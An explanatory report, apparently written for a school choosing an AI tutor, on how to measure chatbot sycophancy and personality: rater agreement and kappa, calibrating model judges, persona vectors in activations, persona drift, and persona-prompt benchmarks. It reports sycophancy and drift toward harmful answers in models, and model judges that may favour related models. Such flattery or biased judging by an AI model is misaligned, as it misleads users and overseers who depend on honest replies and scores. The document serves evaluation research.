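A score's name should describe what a high score means. Pei and colleagues call their measure "sycophancy", but a high score means that the model corrected the user's false belief. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.1, also wrote a character report on each model and seems to have misunderstood the name. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 3.1 405B both received the maximum score of 1.00. The judge correctly interpreted Claude's score as resistance to sycophancy, but interpreted Llama's as "maximum sycophancy" and described the model as perhaps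 too deferential. A buyer who read only the reports would reject Llama as sycophantic, even though it is one of the two most resistant large models. "Corrects false premises" would have been a safer name.

### Hiding the source

Raters should not know which tutor wrote a reply or which system prompt the tutor had. The evaluator can remove product names and shuffle the replies, but raters can often still identify the source from the style.

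A study by Sophie Körner and colleagues, published in *Scientific Reports* in November 2026, found that raters could usually tell whether a person or a model had written a self-description. According to Mainz University, the researchers asked 70 people and seven models open questions in German about their interests, their hopes for the future and their typical behaviour under stress. Each model answered ten times, so there were 140 texts, half of them by models. Ten people and six chatbots then rated the author's personality from each text and guessed whether the author was a person or a model. The people guessed correctly 83% of the time and the chatbots 67%, though the best two chatbots, Gemma and Gemini, did about as well as the average person. Human raters said they recognised the models' texts by their length and their stilted, technical language.

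The human raters also scored the models' texts higher than the human texts on every trait, most of all on emotional stability. Since the raters could usually tell which texts came from a model, their beliefs about AI may have influenced the ratings. But the models had described themselves as more emotionally stable, so the raters may simply have believed what they read.

Mainz University says that both people and chatbots could infer personality traits from the texts, but does not say how accurately. Even perfect accuracy would be of limited use to the school, because the texts were self-descriptions. A rater who reads "I stay calm under pressure" and marks the writer as calm has only recognised the writer's own claim. The school's raters should read tutoring conversations instead.

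### Measuring agreement

At least two people should rate the same replies independently. Suppose two teachers read the same 100 replies and each call 10 of them sycophantic, with these results.

| | Teacher 2: sycophantic | Teacher 2: not sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1: sycophantic | 5 | 5 |
| Teacher 1: not sycophantic | 5 | 85 |

The two teachers agreed on 90 of the 100 replies, but 85 of those were replies that neither of them flagged. Of the 15 replies that at least one teacher flagged, they agreed on only five.

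Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how often the teachers would agree by chance. If each flagged 10% of replies at random, both would flag the same reply 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and both would pass it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so they would agree on 82% of replies. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

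Kappa measures agreement between raters after correcting for chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The correction matters most when a category is rare. If one rater flags 10% of replies and another passes every reply without reading it, they agree on 90% of replies, but their kappa is 0. The model judge in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, matched the experts' majority rating less often, in 83.3% of cases, but reached a kappa of 0.667, which implies that chance agreement was about 50%.

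Careful raters can still get a low kappa if the behaviour is rare. Two teachers might each catch 90% of sycophantic replies, wrongly flag 5% of the others, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the replies are sycophantic, the teachers agree on 86% of all replies and their kappa is 0.72. If a tenth are, they agree on 90% but their kappa falls to 0.56, even though they are just as skilled. Kappas from different sets of replies therefore shouldn't be compared without checking how common the behaviour was in each. Readers can check this if the evaluator publishes the four counts in the table.

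The teachers should then discuss the replies they disagreed on and rewrite the rubric where it was unclear. They need to test the new rubric on a fresh batch of replies, because they have already settled the old cases in conversation.

### Calibrating a model judge

Once the teachers agree well enough, the model judge rates the same replies with the same rubric, and the evaluator compares its ratings with theirs. For a yes-or-no category, the evaluator needs the share of sycophantic replies that the judge correctly flags, s, and the share of acceptable replies that it wrongly flags, f.

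Rare behaviour makes s hard to estimate. Among 200 replies, the teachers might find 20 sycophantic ones. If the judge catches 16 of them, s is 80%, but with so few cases the true figure could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. The teachers can find more cases efficiently by reading extra replies that the judge flagged. They must also read a random sample of the replies it passed, to find cases it missed. The evaluator then has to weight the two groups by how common each is among all the replies.

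The evaluator can then correct the judge's overall count. If t is the true rate of sycophancy, the judge will flag a share

q = s t + f (1 − t), so t = (q − f) / (s − f)

If a judge flags 80% of the replies that show a behaviour (s = 0.80) and 5% of those that don't (f = 0.05), and it flags 14% of all replies, the estimated true rate is (0.14 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 12%.

Here the correction is small, but it can be large when the judge makes different mistakes on different products. Suppose a second tutor also flatters pupils in 12% of replies, but its chirpy style leads the judge to wrongly flag 15% of its acceptable replies. The judge would then flag 23% of this tutor's replies and 14% of the other's, and the school would see a nine-point difference between tutors that flatter equally often. The teachers should therefore check replies from every tutor in the comparison.

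Correlations, the usual measure for ratings on a scale, can hide this kind of problem. Cao and Kosinski (2024), in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures’ personalities*, had ChatGPT-4 and 600 people rate 226 public figures on a ten-item personality questionnaire. The model's ratings correlated with the average human ratings at between .76 and .87, but the correlations would have been the same if the model had rated every person half a point too high. The chatbots in the Mainz study did rate human authors higher than people did on some traits, including openness and self-esteem. An evaluator should compare the average ratings as well as the correlation.

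The result for public figures also doesn't carry over to tutoring replies, so a judge needs calibrating on the kind of text it will rate. ChatGPT-4's training data probably included a great deal about these people, and its ratings may reflect their reputations.

### Comparing two replies at a time

It can be easier to say which of two replies is friendlier than to give each a friendliness score out of five. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit built around such comparisons. It defines a personality trait as anything other than capabilities that distinguishes one model's replies from those of other models, so its list includes formatting and verbosity as well as confidence and enthusiasm. The traits come from research on model quirks, online discussions and automatic searches for differences between models.

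For each pair of replies, a judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the published results) picks the one that shows a trait more, or answers "both" or "neither". The toolkit then calculates a "strength" for each trait. Suppose a model and a reference model answer 500 prompts, and the judge picks one reply as more verbose in 400 of the pairs. The relevance is 400 / 500 = 0.8. Suppose also that the judge picks the model's reply in 340 (85%) of those 400 pairs. The toolkit shuffles the order of the replies, so chance agreement is 50%, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70. The strength is kappa times relevance, or 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56.

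Findeis and colleagues compared six models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where users vote between pairs of replies. A positive number means the model showed the trait more than GPT-4o did.

| Model | Verbose | Bold and italics | Personal pronouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .70 | .69 | .33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | .68 | .71 | .05 |
| Grok-4 | .61 | .43 | .61 |
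| GPT-OSS-20B | .20 | .51 | −.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | .07 | .11 | .17 |
| GPT-5 | −.21 | −.65 | −.07 |

These differences are big enough that a user would notice them. But a strength of .70 measures how consistently Gemini 2.5 Pro was more verbose than GPT-4o, not how much more verbose it was. A model that always wrote one more sentence than GPT-4o could score close to 1.

Multiplying kappa by relevance also makes rare faults look mild. If a tutor flatters pupils in 10% of pairs, the reference tutor never does, and the judge finds no difference in the other 90%, then kappa is 1 and relevance is 0.10, so the strength is 0.10. A tutor that was slightly more flattering than the reference in 55% of pairs and slightly less in the other 45% would also score 0.10. A school would probably worry more about one of these tutors than the other, so it needs to see kappa and relevance separately.

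A comparison can show whether one tutor is better than another, but not whether either is good enough to use. The result also depends on which tutor is the reference. Suppose the school scored each tutor as a percentage of the most patient one on the market. A tutor that gave 60 patient replies out of 100 would score 80% if the leader gave 75. If a new product then gave 90, the tutor's score would fall to 67%, although the tutor hadn't changed. Scores against the current leader therefore can't be compared from one year to the next.

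A fixed reference avoids the problem if the evaluator saves its replies, which remain useful even after the model is no longer available. In April 2025, users noticed that an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on Chatbot Arena behaved differently from the version Meta released. Findeis and colleagues no longer had access to the experimental version, so they used the replies that Chatbot Arena's operators had published. They gave the public version the same prompts and found that the experimental one was almost always more verbose (.97) and more enthusiastic (.95). The evaluator should also record which version of the judge it used, and rate all the saved replies again if the judge changes.

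### Errors that judges make

Judges may favour longer replies. In the MultiPref dataset, two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each chose the better of two replies in about 10,000 conversations. Findeis and colleagues calculated how strongly each group's choices favoured the more verbose reply. The strengths were .30 and .32 for the experts, .37 for both sets of non-experts and .38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For structured formatting, they were .22 and .23 for the experts and .29 for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo therefore favoured verbose, structured replies a little more than the experts did, but its preference for verbosity was almost the same as the non-experts'.

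A reply may be longer because it explains more, so this preference isn't proof of an error. The preference also depended on the task. Chatbot Arena users favoured concise replies for professional emails and verbose ones for songwriting, so subtracting a fixed penalty for length would create new mistakes. An evaluator can test the judge by adding a few sentences with no new content to some replies and having the judge rate them again. A higher score for patience would show that the judge rewards padding.

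Judges may also favour related models. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting*, Claude Opus 4.1 gave itself full marks for resisting false premises. It gave Llama 3.1 405B full marks too, so this isn't clear evidence of favouritism, but nobody can rule it out without human ratings. Contreras's judges skipped models from their own developers, so some models faced a stricter panel than others. The evaluator can correct for this by having every judge rate the same replies from other developers' models, measuring each judge's strictness, and adjusting the scores.

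Using several judges doesn't help with errors they share. *Evaluating Personality Traits of Large Language Models Through Scenario-Based Interpretive Benchmarking* (2025) had a judge model score answers to psychological scenarios for traits such as emotional stability and adaptability, then checked whether other judge models gave consistent scores. Such agreement is evidence of reliability but not validity. On responsiveness, Contreras's judges agreed with the models' self-descriptions more than people did.

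Findeis and colleagues let evaluators save money by asking a judge to rate many traits at once, but a judge that has just marked a reply as friendlier may be more likely to mark it as more polite too. The traits would then seem related because the judge rated them together. Rating each trait separately on a small sample and comparing the results would show whether this happens.

The published systems differ most in how well they checked their judges.

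| System | Categories | Prompts or questions | Judge | Check against people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues | Reasoning, sycophancy, neutrality, robustness, Myers-Briggs type | 21, including two for sycophancy | Claude Opus 4.1 | None reported |
| Findeis and colleagues | Traits of tone, style and format | 500 from Chatbot Arena | Gemini 2.5 Flash | One of the researchers rated replies |
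| Contreras | Responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness, verbosity | 20 casual messages | Three models, which skipped their own developers' models | 151 people rated 300 replies |
| Körner and colleagues | Big Five traits and self-esteem | Open questions about the author | Six chatbots | Ten people rated the texts |

Contreras's design is the best one for the school to copy, using the school's own prompts and rubric. Findeis and colleagues report strong agreement between their judge and the human ratings, but those ratings came from one person who helped build the system, so they don't show how far independent raters would agree. Their method is better for a developer who wants to know what changed between two versions of a tutor and can then read the replies that differed most.

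## Measuring traits and personas in a model's internal activity

Teachers and model judges can rate only what a tutor writes, but researchers who run the model on their own computers can also measure the activity inside it. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or word fragment. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, each list has 3,584 numbers. Several research groups now use activations to score traits without asking the model about itself.

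### Turning a trait into a direction

To measure patience, an evaluator collects a set of patient replies and a set of impatient ones from the tutor, usually by instructing it to behave each way. The evaluator averages the activations over each set and subtracts the impatient average from the patient one. Anything the two sets share, such as the topics of the questions, largely cancels out. The difference is a direction that points from impatient towards patient.

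Suppose a model had only two activations. If patient replies average (4, 5) and impatient replies average (1, 1), the direction v is (3, 4), and its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5. The evaluator scores a new reply with activations a by projecting it onto v:

score = (a · v) / |v|

A reply at (2, 3) scores (2 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 3.6. The average impatient reply scores 1.4 and the average patient one 6.4, so this reply lies 44% of the way from impatient to patient. A reply at (6, 0) has very different activations but also scores 3.6, because projection onto v leaves out any difference at right angles to v.

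Researchers compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.

### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic developed a procedure that uses a written description of a trait to find a matching direction in a model's internal activity, which they called a persona vector. They tested traits including evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the procedure to two other open models and four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. For each trait, they combined 20 questions with five wordings of the instruction. A model judge scored every reply for the trait and for coherence, and only replies that passed both checks went into the averages.

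In OLMo 3 7B, usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. Vectors from early in pre-training still influenced the finished chat model. This fits the account by Marks and colleagues, in which post-training selects a character that the model has already learned to simulate.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, used persona vectors to predict a chatbot's behaviour from its system prompt alone. They had Claude write prompts that asked for a trait at one of five levels, then projected the activations at the end of each prompt onto that trait's persona vector. The requested level explained 73 to 90% of the variation in scores for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, but about 56% for sycophancy and 34% for hallucination.

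These figures probably overstate how well the method works. Claude also wrote the instructions that defined the vectors, so the two sets of prompts may use similar wording, and the researchers picked the layer that gave the best fit. They also didn't compare the scores with ratings of the chatbots' replies. When 80 people designed their own chatbots, their expectations differed from the scores on 11 of 15 traits. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge chatbots, but the scores could be wrong instead.

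*PERSONA* (2026) reports a different check, in which adding more of a vector to a model's activations changed the model's Big Five questionnaire scores almost proportionally, with correlations above .9 for most traits. This connects the vectors to self-reports, which are weak evidence of behaviour.

Some traits don't yield a vector. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The second model refused to write examples of "evil" replies, so there was nothing to average. Other traits were already strong without any instruction. On a list of eight teaching traits, such as "patient" and "gentle", this was true of six in Qwen3-8B and seven in gpt-oss-20b. A school that compared AI tutors on these traits might find that nearly all the tutors score high.

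### What a vector's name can hide

Researchers name a vector after the instruction that produced it, but the instruction may have changed more than the trait. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) compared two sets of texts presenting the same seven false facts. One set scored higher on sycophancy for every fact, but the prompt used to generate it had told the model to assert the claim and never qualify it. The researchers warn that the score may reflect this wording rather than the misalignment they wanted to detect.

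One trait name may also cover two different things. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of two small Llama models, using five sycophancy datasets. The datasets fell into two clusters. A classifier trained on one dataset worked well on others in the same cluster and poorly on those in the other cluster. They leave open whether the clusters come from the model or from their method, but the result fits Vennemeyer and colleagues' finding that agreement and praise can change separately. Emotional validation was rare in the replies that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used for their sycophancy vector, so such a vector could miss a tutor that flatters pupils mostly by soothing them.

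Researchers often test a vector by adding it to the activations and checking whether the trait becomes stronger. A positive result shows that the vector can strengthen the trait, but not that it represents the trait. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many vectors pointing in different directions produce the same behaviour. The earliest vectors from OLMo already influenced the trait, even though their cosine similarity with the final ones was only about .3.

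### Do character types share a structure?

Lu and colleagues applied the same idea to characters. For each of their 275 roles, they collected 1,200 replies from each of three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) and averaged the activations of the replies that stayed in role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the roles differ most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the largest share of the remaining differences, and so on. To compare models, they correlated the roles' positions along each component.

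| Component | What it seems to separate | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| First | Characters such as bard and ghost from roles such as reviewer and consultant | Above .92 for every pair |
| Second | Hive and swarm from teenager and amateur in Qwen and Llama; informal from systematic roles in Gemma | .89 for Qwen and Llama, below .61 with Gemma |
| Third | Caregiver from hacker in Qwen; idealist from robot in Llama; archaeologist from teacher in Gemma | .56 for Qwen and Llama, near zero with Gemma |

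The models' default persona is almost at one end of the first component, near the reviewers and consultants, but well inside the range on the other components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an "Assistant Axis" as the average activations of the default persona minus the average over the roles. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar contrast only as a measuring scale, without assuming that a model has one true Assistant direction.

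This is good evidence that the models share one dimension, though it is poor evidence for a shared list of character types. Mentors and jesters may well differ in how much they resemble an assistant, but the other differences between characters vary from model to model. All three models received the same roles, questions and instructions, which could make them look more alike on the first component. Part of that component may also be prose style, since a bard writes very differently from a consultant.

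### Drift and language

The axis tracks how far a model has moved from its default persona during a conversation. Lu and colleagues simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with three models playing the user. Philosophical discussions about AI, along with the emotional conversations already described, moved the models furthest from their default.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. A model's position therefore seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on its previous position, although the user's message also depends on the conversation so far. A school should test how a model responds to single messages from upset users as well as to long conversations.

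A reply's position on the axis correlated at .39 to .52 with how often the model later gave harmful answers, but distance from the default isn't a fault in itself. The demon role gave more harmful answers than the angel role, though both were about equally far from the default.

*ContextEcho* (2026) used models' outputs rather than their internal activity to measure drift, so it could cover 23 frontier models from ten organisations. Many of them drifted during long coding sessions, whereas Lu and colleagues found that coding keeps models close to their default persona. Session length may explain the difference, since one analysis in *ContextEcho* followed models for up to 1,500 steps. But some models drifted almost immediately, so the two methods may also measure different things.

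An axis built in English may not suit other languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt the axis for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages. Two English versions had a cosine similarity of .969, while the other languages' similarity to English ranged from .911 for Spanish to .378 for Swahili. Two Swahili versions had a similarity of .886, so noise explains little of the Swahili result. Nobody checked the machine translations, which may be worse in languages with less text online. Still, a developer whose pupils write in Swahili shouldn't use the English axis to decide whether the tutor has drifted.

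### A Big Five score from activations

*Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Ma, Zhang and Weng, 2026) proposes using activations to measure traits because questionnaire scores change with the wording. The method instructs a model to show a trait, to avoid it, and to answer neutrally. A judge scores the first two sets of replies from 0 to 100, and projecting the activations shows where the neutral replies lie between them. If the judge gives 10 to the replies that avoid the trait and 90 to those that show it, and the neutral replies lie 44% of the way from the first set to the second, the trait score is 10 + 0.44 × 80 = 45.2.

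They repeated each method with ten sets of prompts. The table gives the average and standard deviation for two traits.

| Method | Openness, Qwen 2.5 7B | Openness, Llama 3 8B | Extraversion, Qwen 2.5 7B | Extraversion, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-item questionnaire | 82.5 ± 6.4 | 72.5 ± 5.8 | 47.5 ± 10.5 | 57.5 ± 9.8 |
| 120-item questionnaire | 87.5 ± 3.7 | 86.0 ± 3.4 | 66.7 ± 12.8 | 74.0 ± 7.1 |
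| Judge's rating of open answers | 82.5 ± 1.1 | 96.2 ± 1.9 | 58.8 ± 15.3 | 39.3 ± 4.4 |
| Activations | 83.6 ± 0.8 | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 42.9 ± 2.5 | 51.0 ± 1.3 |

The activation score varied least on every trait, and by a large margin on extraversion. But the methods rank the models differently. Qwen scores higher on openness in both questionnaires, while Llama scores more than ten points higher with the other two methods. On extraversion, the activation score and the questionnaires give the same ranking, and the judge gives the opposite one. Ma and colleagues mainly claim that the activation score is stable, and their results support that. Finding out which ranking is right would require comparing the scores with how the models behave in other tasks.

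### From a feature to social behaviour

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, did look at other tasks, using one model with 8 billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs, each with two opposite reactions to the same situation, and looked for a feature that was active for one kind of reaction but not the other.

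The conscientiousness feature was active for 347 of the conscientious reactions and 31 of the careless ones. When the researchers reworded the texts, the counts were 349 and 20, so the feature doesn't depend on particular phrases. For the neuroticism feature, rewording reduced the gap between the two counts from 274 to 151.

Zhang and colleagues then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model answered questions from TRAIT, the scenario test described earlier. The model chose the extraverted answer 45% of the time normally, 66% with the extraversion feature strengthened and 40% with it weakened. For openness, the corresponding figures were 52%, 54% and 52%, so changing the feature had almost no effect.

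The same changes affected performance on social tasks. Strengthening agreeableness improved abilities such as managing anger but worsened performance on some tasks that call for self-direction. The researchers say that these patterns match findings about people. But with so many abilities and such a large human literature, some matches are easy to find. The experiment also measures the effects of changing a feature, so a school couldn't use it to find out which of two unaltered tutors is more agreeable.

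### Trait relations in people and in a model

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, tested whether traits that people associate with each other are also related inside a model. Their human data came from an online quiz in which 3.4 million people rated fictional characters on scales such as "cowardly" to "brave". For 385 of these scales, the researchers built a direction in Qwen 2.5 7B's internal activity, then calculated the similarity between every pair of directions. These similarities correlated at .77 with the relations between the same traits in the human ratings, and at .71 after the researchers excluded near-synonyms.

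Two components explained 59% of the variation among the model's directions. One resembles intellectual competence and the other social warmth, the two dimensions psychologists have long found in people's impressions of one another. An evaluator who wants a few broad categories for how a tutor comes across could reasonably start with these two.

Geng and colleagues also projected the dialogue of 256 characters that they hadn't used to build the directions. The resulting profiles had a median correlation of .33 with people's ratings of the characters. In one mismatch, Aladdin's clever talk made him look studious and disciplined, while people see him as a spontaneous idler. The scores reflect how a character talks, which isn't always what the character is like. Like ChatGPT's answers about barbers, they don't describe the model's own personality.

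### Using activations to test a tutor

A school that buys a tutor from a company usually can't see the tutor's activations. Even with access to the activations of two tutors, it couldn't compare their raw projections if they ran on different models, because each model has its own activations and scale. The method is more practical for a developer who wants to monitor a single tutor over time and runs it on an open model.

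The developer should first calibrate the projections against teachers' ratings, as with a model judge, separately for each language and each kind of sycophancy on the definition sheet. If the projections and ratings agree, the developer can score every reply automatically and send the most suspicious ones to a teacher. After any retraining, the developer has to rebuild the vector or at least repeat the calibration.

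## Assigning personas to the model under test

The company behind the school's tutor might let teachers give it a persona, such as a patient mentor or a strict examiner. The school's earlier results cover only the tutor without a persona, so an evaluator would have to test it again with each one that pupils will meet.

A persona can go wrong in several ways. An AI tutor told to be a strict examiner might soften as soon as a pupil complains, or be strict about essays and lenient in chat. It might exaggerate the role and be harsh with everyone. It might also play the examiner perfectly but make more arithmetic mistakes than it would without the persona. A test for one of these faults will usually miss the others.

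### What a persona prompt contains

The shortest personas are a single sentence. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment under Big Five Personality Prompting*, Kao and Volkova told six models only that they were high or low in one Big Five trait, such as extraversion. Longer personas read like character sheets. The profiles in *PersonaArena* (2026) cover background, occupation, personality traits and life experiences. A character sheet for the tutor might look like this:

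| Field | Example | What a rater can check |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Maths tutor who used to mark national exams | Whether its advice sounds like an examiner's |
| Traits | Patient, blunt, sparing with praise | How often it praises across many replies |
| Speech | Short sentences, no exclamation marks | A program can count these |
| Background | Taught in Leeds for twenty years | Whether it contradicts this when asked |
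| Limits | Never solves set homework for the pupil | Whether it breaks the rule |

The persona usually goes in the system prompt. *PersonaGym* (Samuel, Zou and colleagues, 2024) names the persona and then asks the model to "closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona". If the persona is a ten-year-old study partner, a model that gets fractions wrong is following that instruction. A school that wants only the manner of a ten-year-old should say so in the prompt and tell the model to stay accurate.

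### Does the persona hold across tasks?

Reusens and colleagues used four kinds of persona: the 32 Big Five combinations, happy or sad people, people in six occupations, and people with four political positions (economically left or right, socially libertarian or authoritarian). They chose these kinds because earlier research had studied them, a survey existed for each, and they differ in how openly they show in language. For example, sadness is easy to spot in someone's writing, but an accountant may never mention accounts.

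Five open models played each persona in five runs. They completed the surveys, wrote the essays and social media posts, and answered eight open questions, such as one about music. In the conversation task, a small Llama model responded to the persona's first reply, and the persona then answered again. GPT-4o judged everything except the surveys. Its agreement with the researchers' labels, measured on 100 examples, had a kappa of .68.

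The researchers measured consistency with entropy, which shows how scattered the labels are:

H = −Σ P(x) log P(x) / log |X|

P(x) is the share of responses with label x, and |X| is the number of possible labels. H is 0 if every response sounds happy and 1 if half sound happy and half sad. The scale is strict, since nine happy responses and one sad one already give 0.47. These are the scores for the characteristic the prompt assigned, in three of the models.

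| Model | Happiness | Occupation | Personality | Political stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | .18 | .21 | .25 | .41 |
| Ministral 8B | .26 | .38 | .38 | .51 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .07 | .23 | .27 | .40 |

Personas based on happiness and occupation were the most consistent, and those based on political stance were the least. But the political personas mostly failed because their answers had no political content, which the measure treats as a random answer, even though a libertarian can talk about music without mentioning the state and still be in character.

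Low entropy doesn't prove that the persona worked, either. When Llama 3.3 70B played an occupation, its happiness score was .05, slightly better than when the prompt assigned happiness. Models consistently sound cheerful by default. A model that was told to be sad but always wrote cheerfully would score a perfect 0. Reusens and colleagues therefore also checked which label each persona produced, and most matched the instruction. Careless and antagonistic personas were among those that matched less reliably.

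Kao and Volkova found a similar weakness in questionnaire answers. When told to have low agreeableness, Claude 3 Haiku still averaged 3.39 out of 5. Gemma 2 came much closer, averaging 1.33, but it did not endorse "Insult people" in any of 100 runs, so an average can hide a behaviour that a model won't adopt. *Fame Fades, Nature Remains* (2026) also reports that portrayals get much worse for characters with bad morals or hostile relationships. This may suit a school, but it is a problem for someone who wants a convincing bully for teacher training.

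The most important result for a tutor is that personas were less consistent in single replies and conversations than in surveys, essays and posts. In single replies and conversations, the characteristics that the prompt assigned were no more consistent than those it left open. A second reply helped a little, because it gave the model more room to show the persona, but longer conversations may have the opposite effect. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt had 38 people rate professional training dialogues. The model's replies got worse over the turns, while replies written by people got better.

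### Accurate portrait or stereotype?

The model fills in traits that the persona description leaves out. In Qwen 2.5 32B, sad personas came across as more introverted, less conscientious and less open than happy ones, and were more likely to seem to have artistic jobs. Right-wing and authoritarian personas were less agreeable than their opposites. Every occupational persona except the economist came across as extraverted.

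This shows that the model links economics with introversion. The study didn't survey real economists, so it can't establish whether the link is a false stereotype. Even if the link is true, a model could exaggerate it, for example by making 95% of simulated economists introverted when the real figure might be 55%. A teacher who picks "retired economist" for the tutor probably wants neither a false stereotype nor a caricature, and can avoid leaving the model to guess by writing the relevant traits into the sheet.

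### PersonaGym and the trouble with one score

PersonaGym creates a separate set of questions for each persona. A model picks suitable settings from a list of 150 and writes questions for five tasks. Answering as the persona, the model under test has to choose an action, justify an action, speak in a fitting style, stay consistent when asked about the persona, and respond to provocation without becoming toxic. The fixed version has 200 personas and 10,000 questions, or 50 per persona.

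Two model judges mark every answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers average the marks to get a PersonaScore. For each question, the judges also see an example answer at every mark, written by another model for that persona. Samuel and colleagues checked the marks against human ratings and describe PersonaScore as aligned with human judgement. GPT-4.1 got the same PersonaScore as Llama 3 8B, a much smaller and older model.

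That tie is hard to interpret because the score averages qualities a buyer would want to see separately. More appropriate answers score higher on toxicity control, so a model asked to play a foul-mouthed sailor gains on that task by staying polite but probably loses on style. If a model also writes the example of an ideal cowboy answer, the judges may reward answers that match that model's portrayal of cowboys. A high mark would then show that the persona is recognisable, but it could be the caricature the school wants to avoid.

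### How direct scoring fails

Most studies of personas ask a judge for one overall score. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue that such judges overrate replies that are fluent and helpful but out of character. They tested this with dialogues written to show a high or low level of one trait. In the easy test, a judge saw each reply with the right persona description and with its opposite. The hard test used subtler mismatches, such as a reply written for an extravert but attributed to an agreeable person.

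Their alternative, PRISM, uses three narrower questions about the reply's purpose, how it treats the other person, and its style. For each, the judge chooses between "fits the persona", "unclear" and "opposite". The score is based on the probability the judge gives to "fits the persona", not on the option it chooses. For example, a reply with probabilities of .9, .6 and .3 scores .6.

The table shows the hard test. In the "pairs" columns, a judge earns a point for scoring the right match above a wrong one and half a point for a tie. In the "strict" columns, the judge must score the right match above both wrong ones, with no credit for ties.

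| Judge | Direct, pairs | Direct, strict | PRISM, pairs | PRISM, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 71.7 | 36.5 | 80.9 | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 | 58.3 | 3.9 | 75.9 | 60.3 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 20.0 | 71.7 | 54.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.0 | 40.9 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.9 | 44.6 | – | – |

On the strict measure, a small open model with PRISM easily beats GPT-5.4, but much of that lead comes from ties. A judge using a five-point scale will often give the same score twice, while probabilities almost never tie. In the easy test, each right match has one rival, so we can separate ties from errors. Direct scoring with Qwen got 85.9 on pairs and 77.8 on the strict measure, so 16% of its comparisons were ties and only 6% were wrong. PRISM had no ties and was wrong in 2.4%. That gain is real but smaller than the strict scores suggest. On the hard test's pairs, Qwen with PRISM leads GPT-5.4 by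 just two points.

Some near misses may also be fair matches, since a friendly, talkative reply can suit an agreeable person as well as an extravert. The three questions matter less than how they are scored. With Llama as the judge, the style question alone did as well as all three together on the hard test.

Direct scores also shifted noticeably when Li and colleagues replaced the five-point scale with a seven-point one. The school should ask about one feature of the persona at a time and keep the scale fixed, both of which take little effort. PRISM itself needs access to the judge's probabilities, which usually means using an open model.

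Precise rules, such as "never solves set homework", are easier still to judge. In *RoleFUZZER* (2026), people and a GPT-5 mini judge rated how badly each reply broke the principles in a role description. The judge agreed with people on 76.1% of ratings, about as often as people agreed with each other (77.0%). For clear breaches, the figures were 90.7% and 91.0%, though agreement on a rare fault is always high.

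### Famous and invented characters

People and model judges may prefer different replies when a model plays a well-known character. In one case from *JudgeProfile* (2026), a user greets Obi-Wan Kenobi, and one reply plays the Jedi while the other explains that it is an AI. Six of seven people preferred the Jedi and the seventh had no preference, but 12 of 21 model judges preferred the AI's disclaimer. None of the judges rated the disclaimer as more creative. They seem to have graded it by the standards for an assistant's answer, so a rubric for role-play should specify whether staying in character takes priority.

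Model judges can also struggle to recognise a character. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people and models could identify the speaker in a passage of dialogue. People were right 90.8% of the time, compared with about 69% for the best models then available.

*Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation* (Peng and Chen, 2026) points out that the model under test may remember a famous character from its training data, so a good performance doesn't necessarily show that it can follow a description. Using invented characters avoids this problem. The judge may also remember a famous character, so *PHASE-Tree* (2026) allows credit only for traits in the supplied profile.

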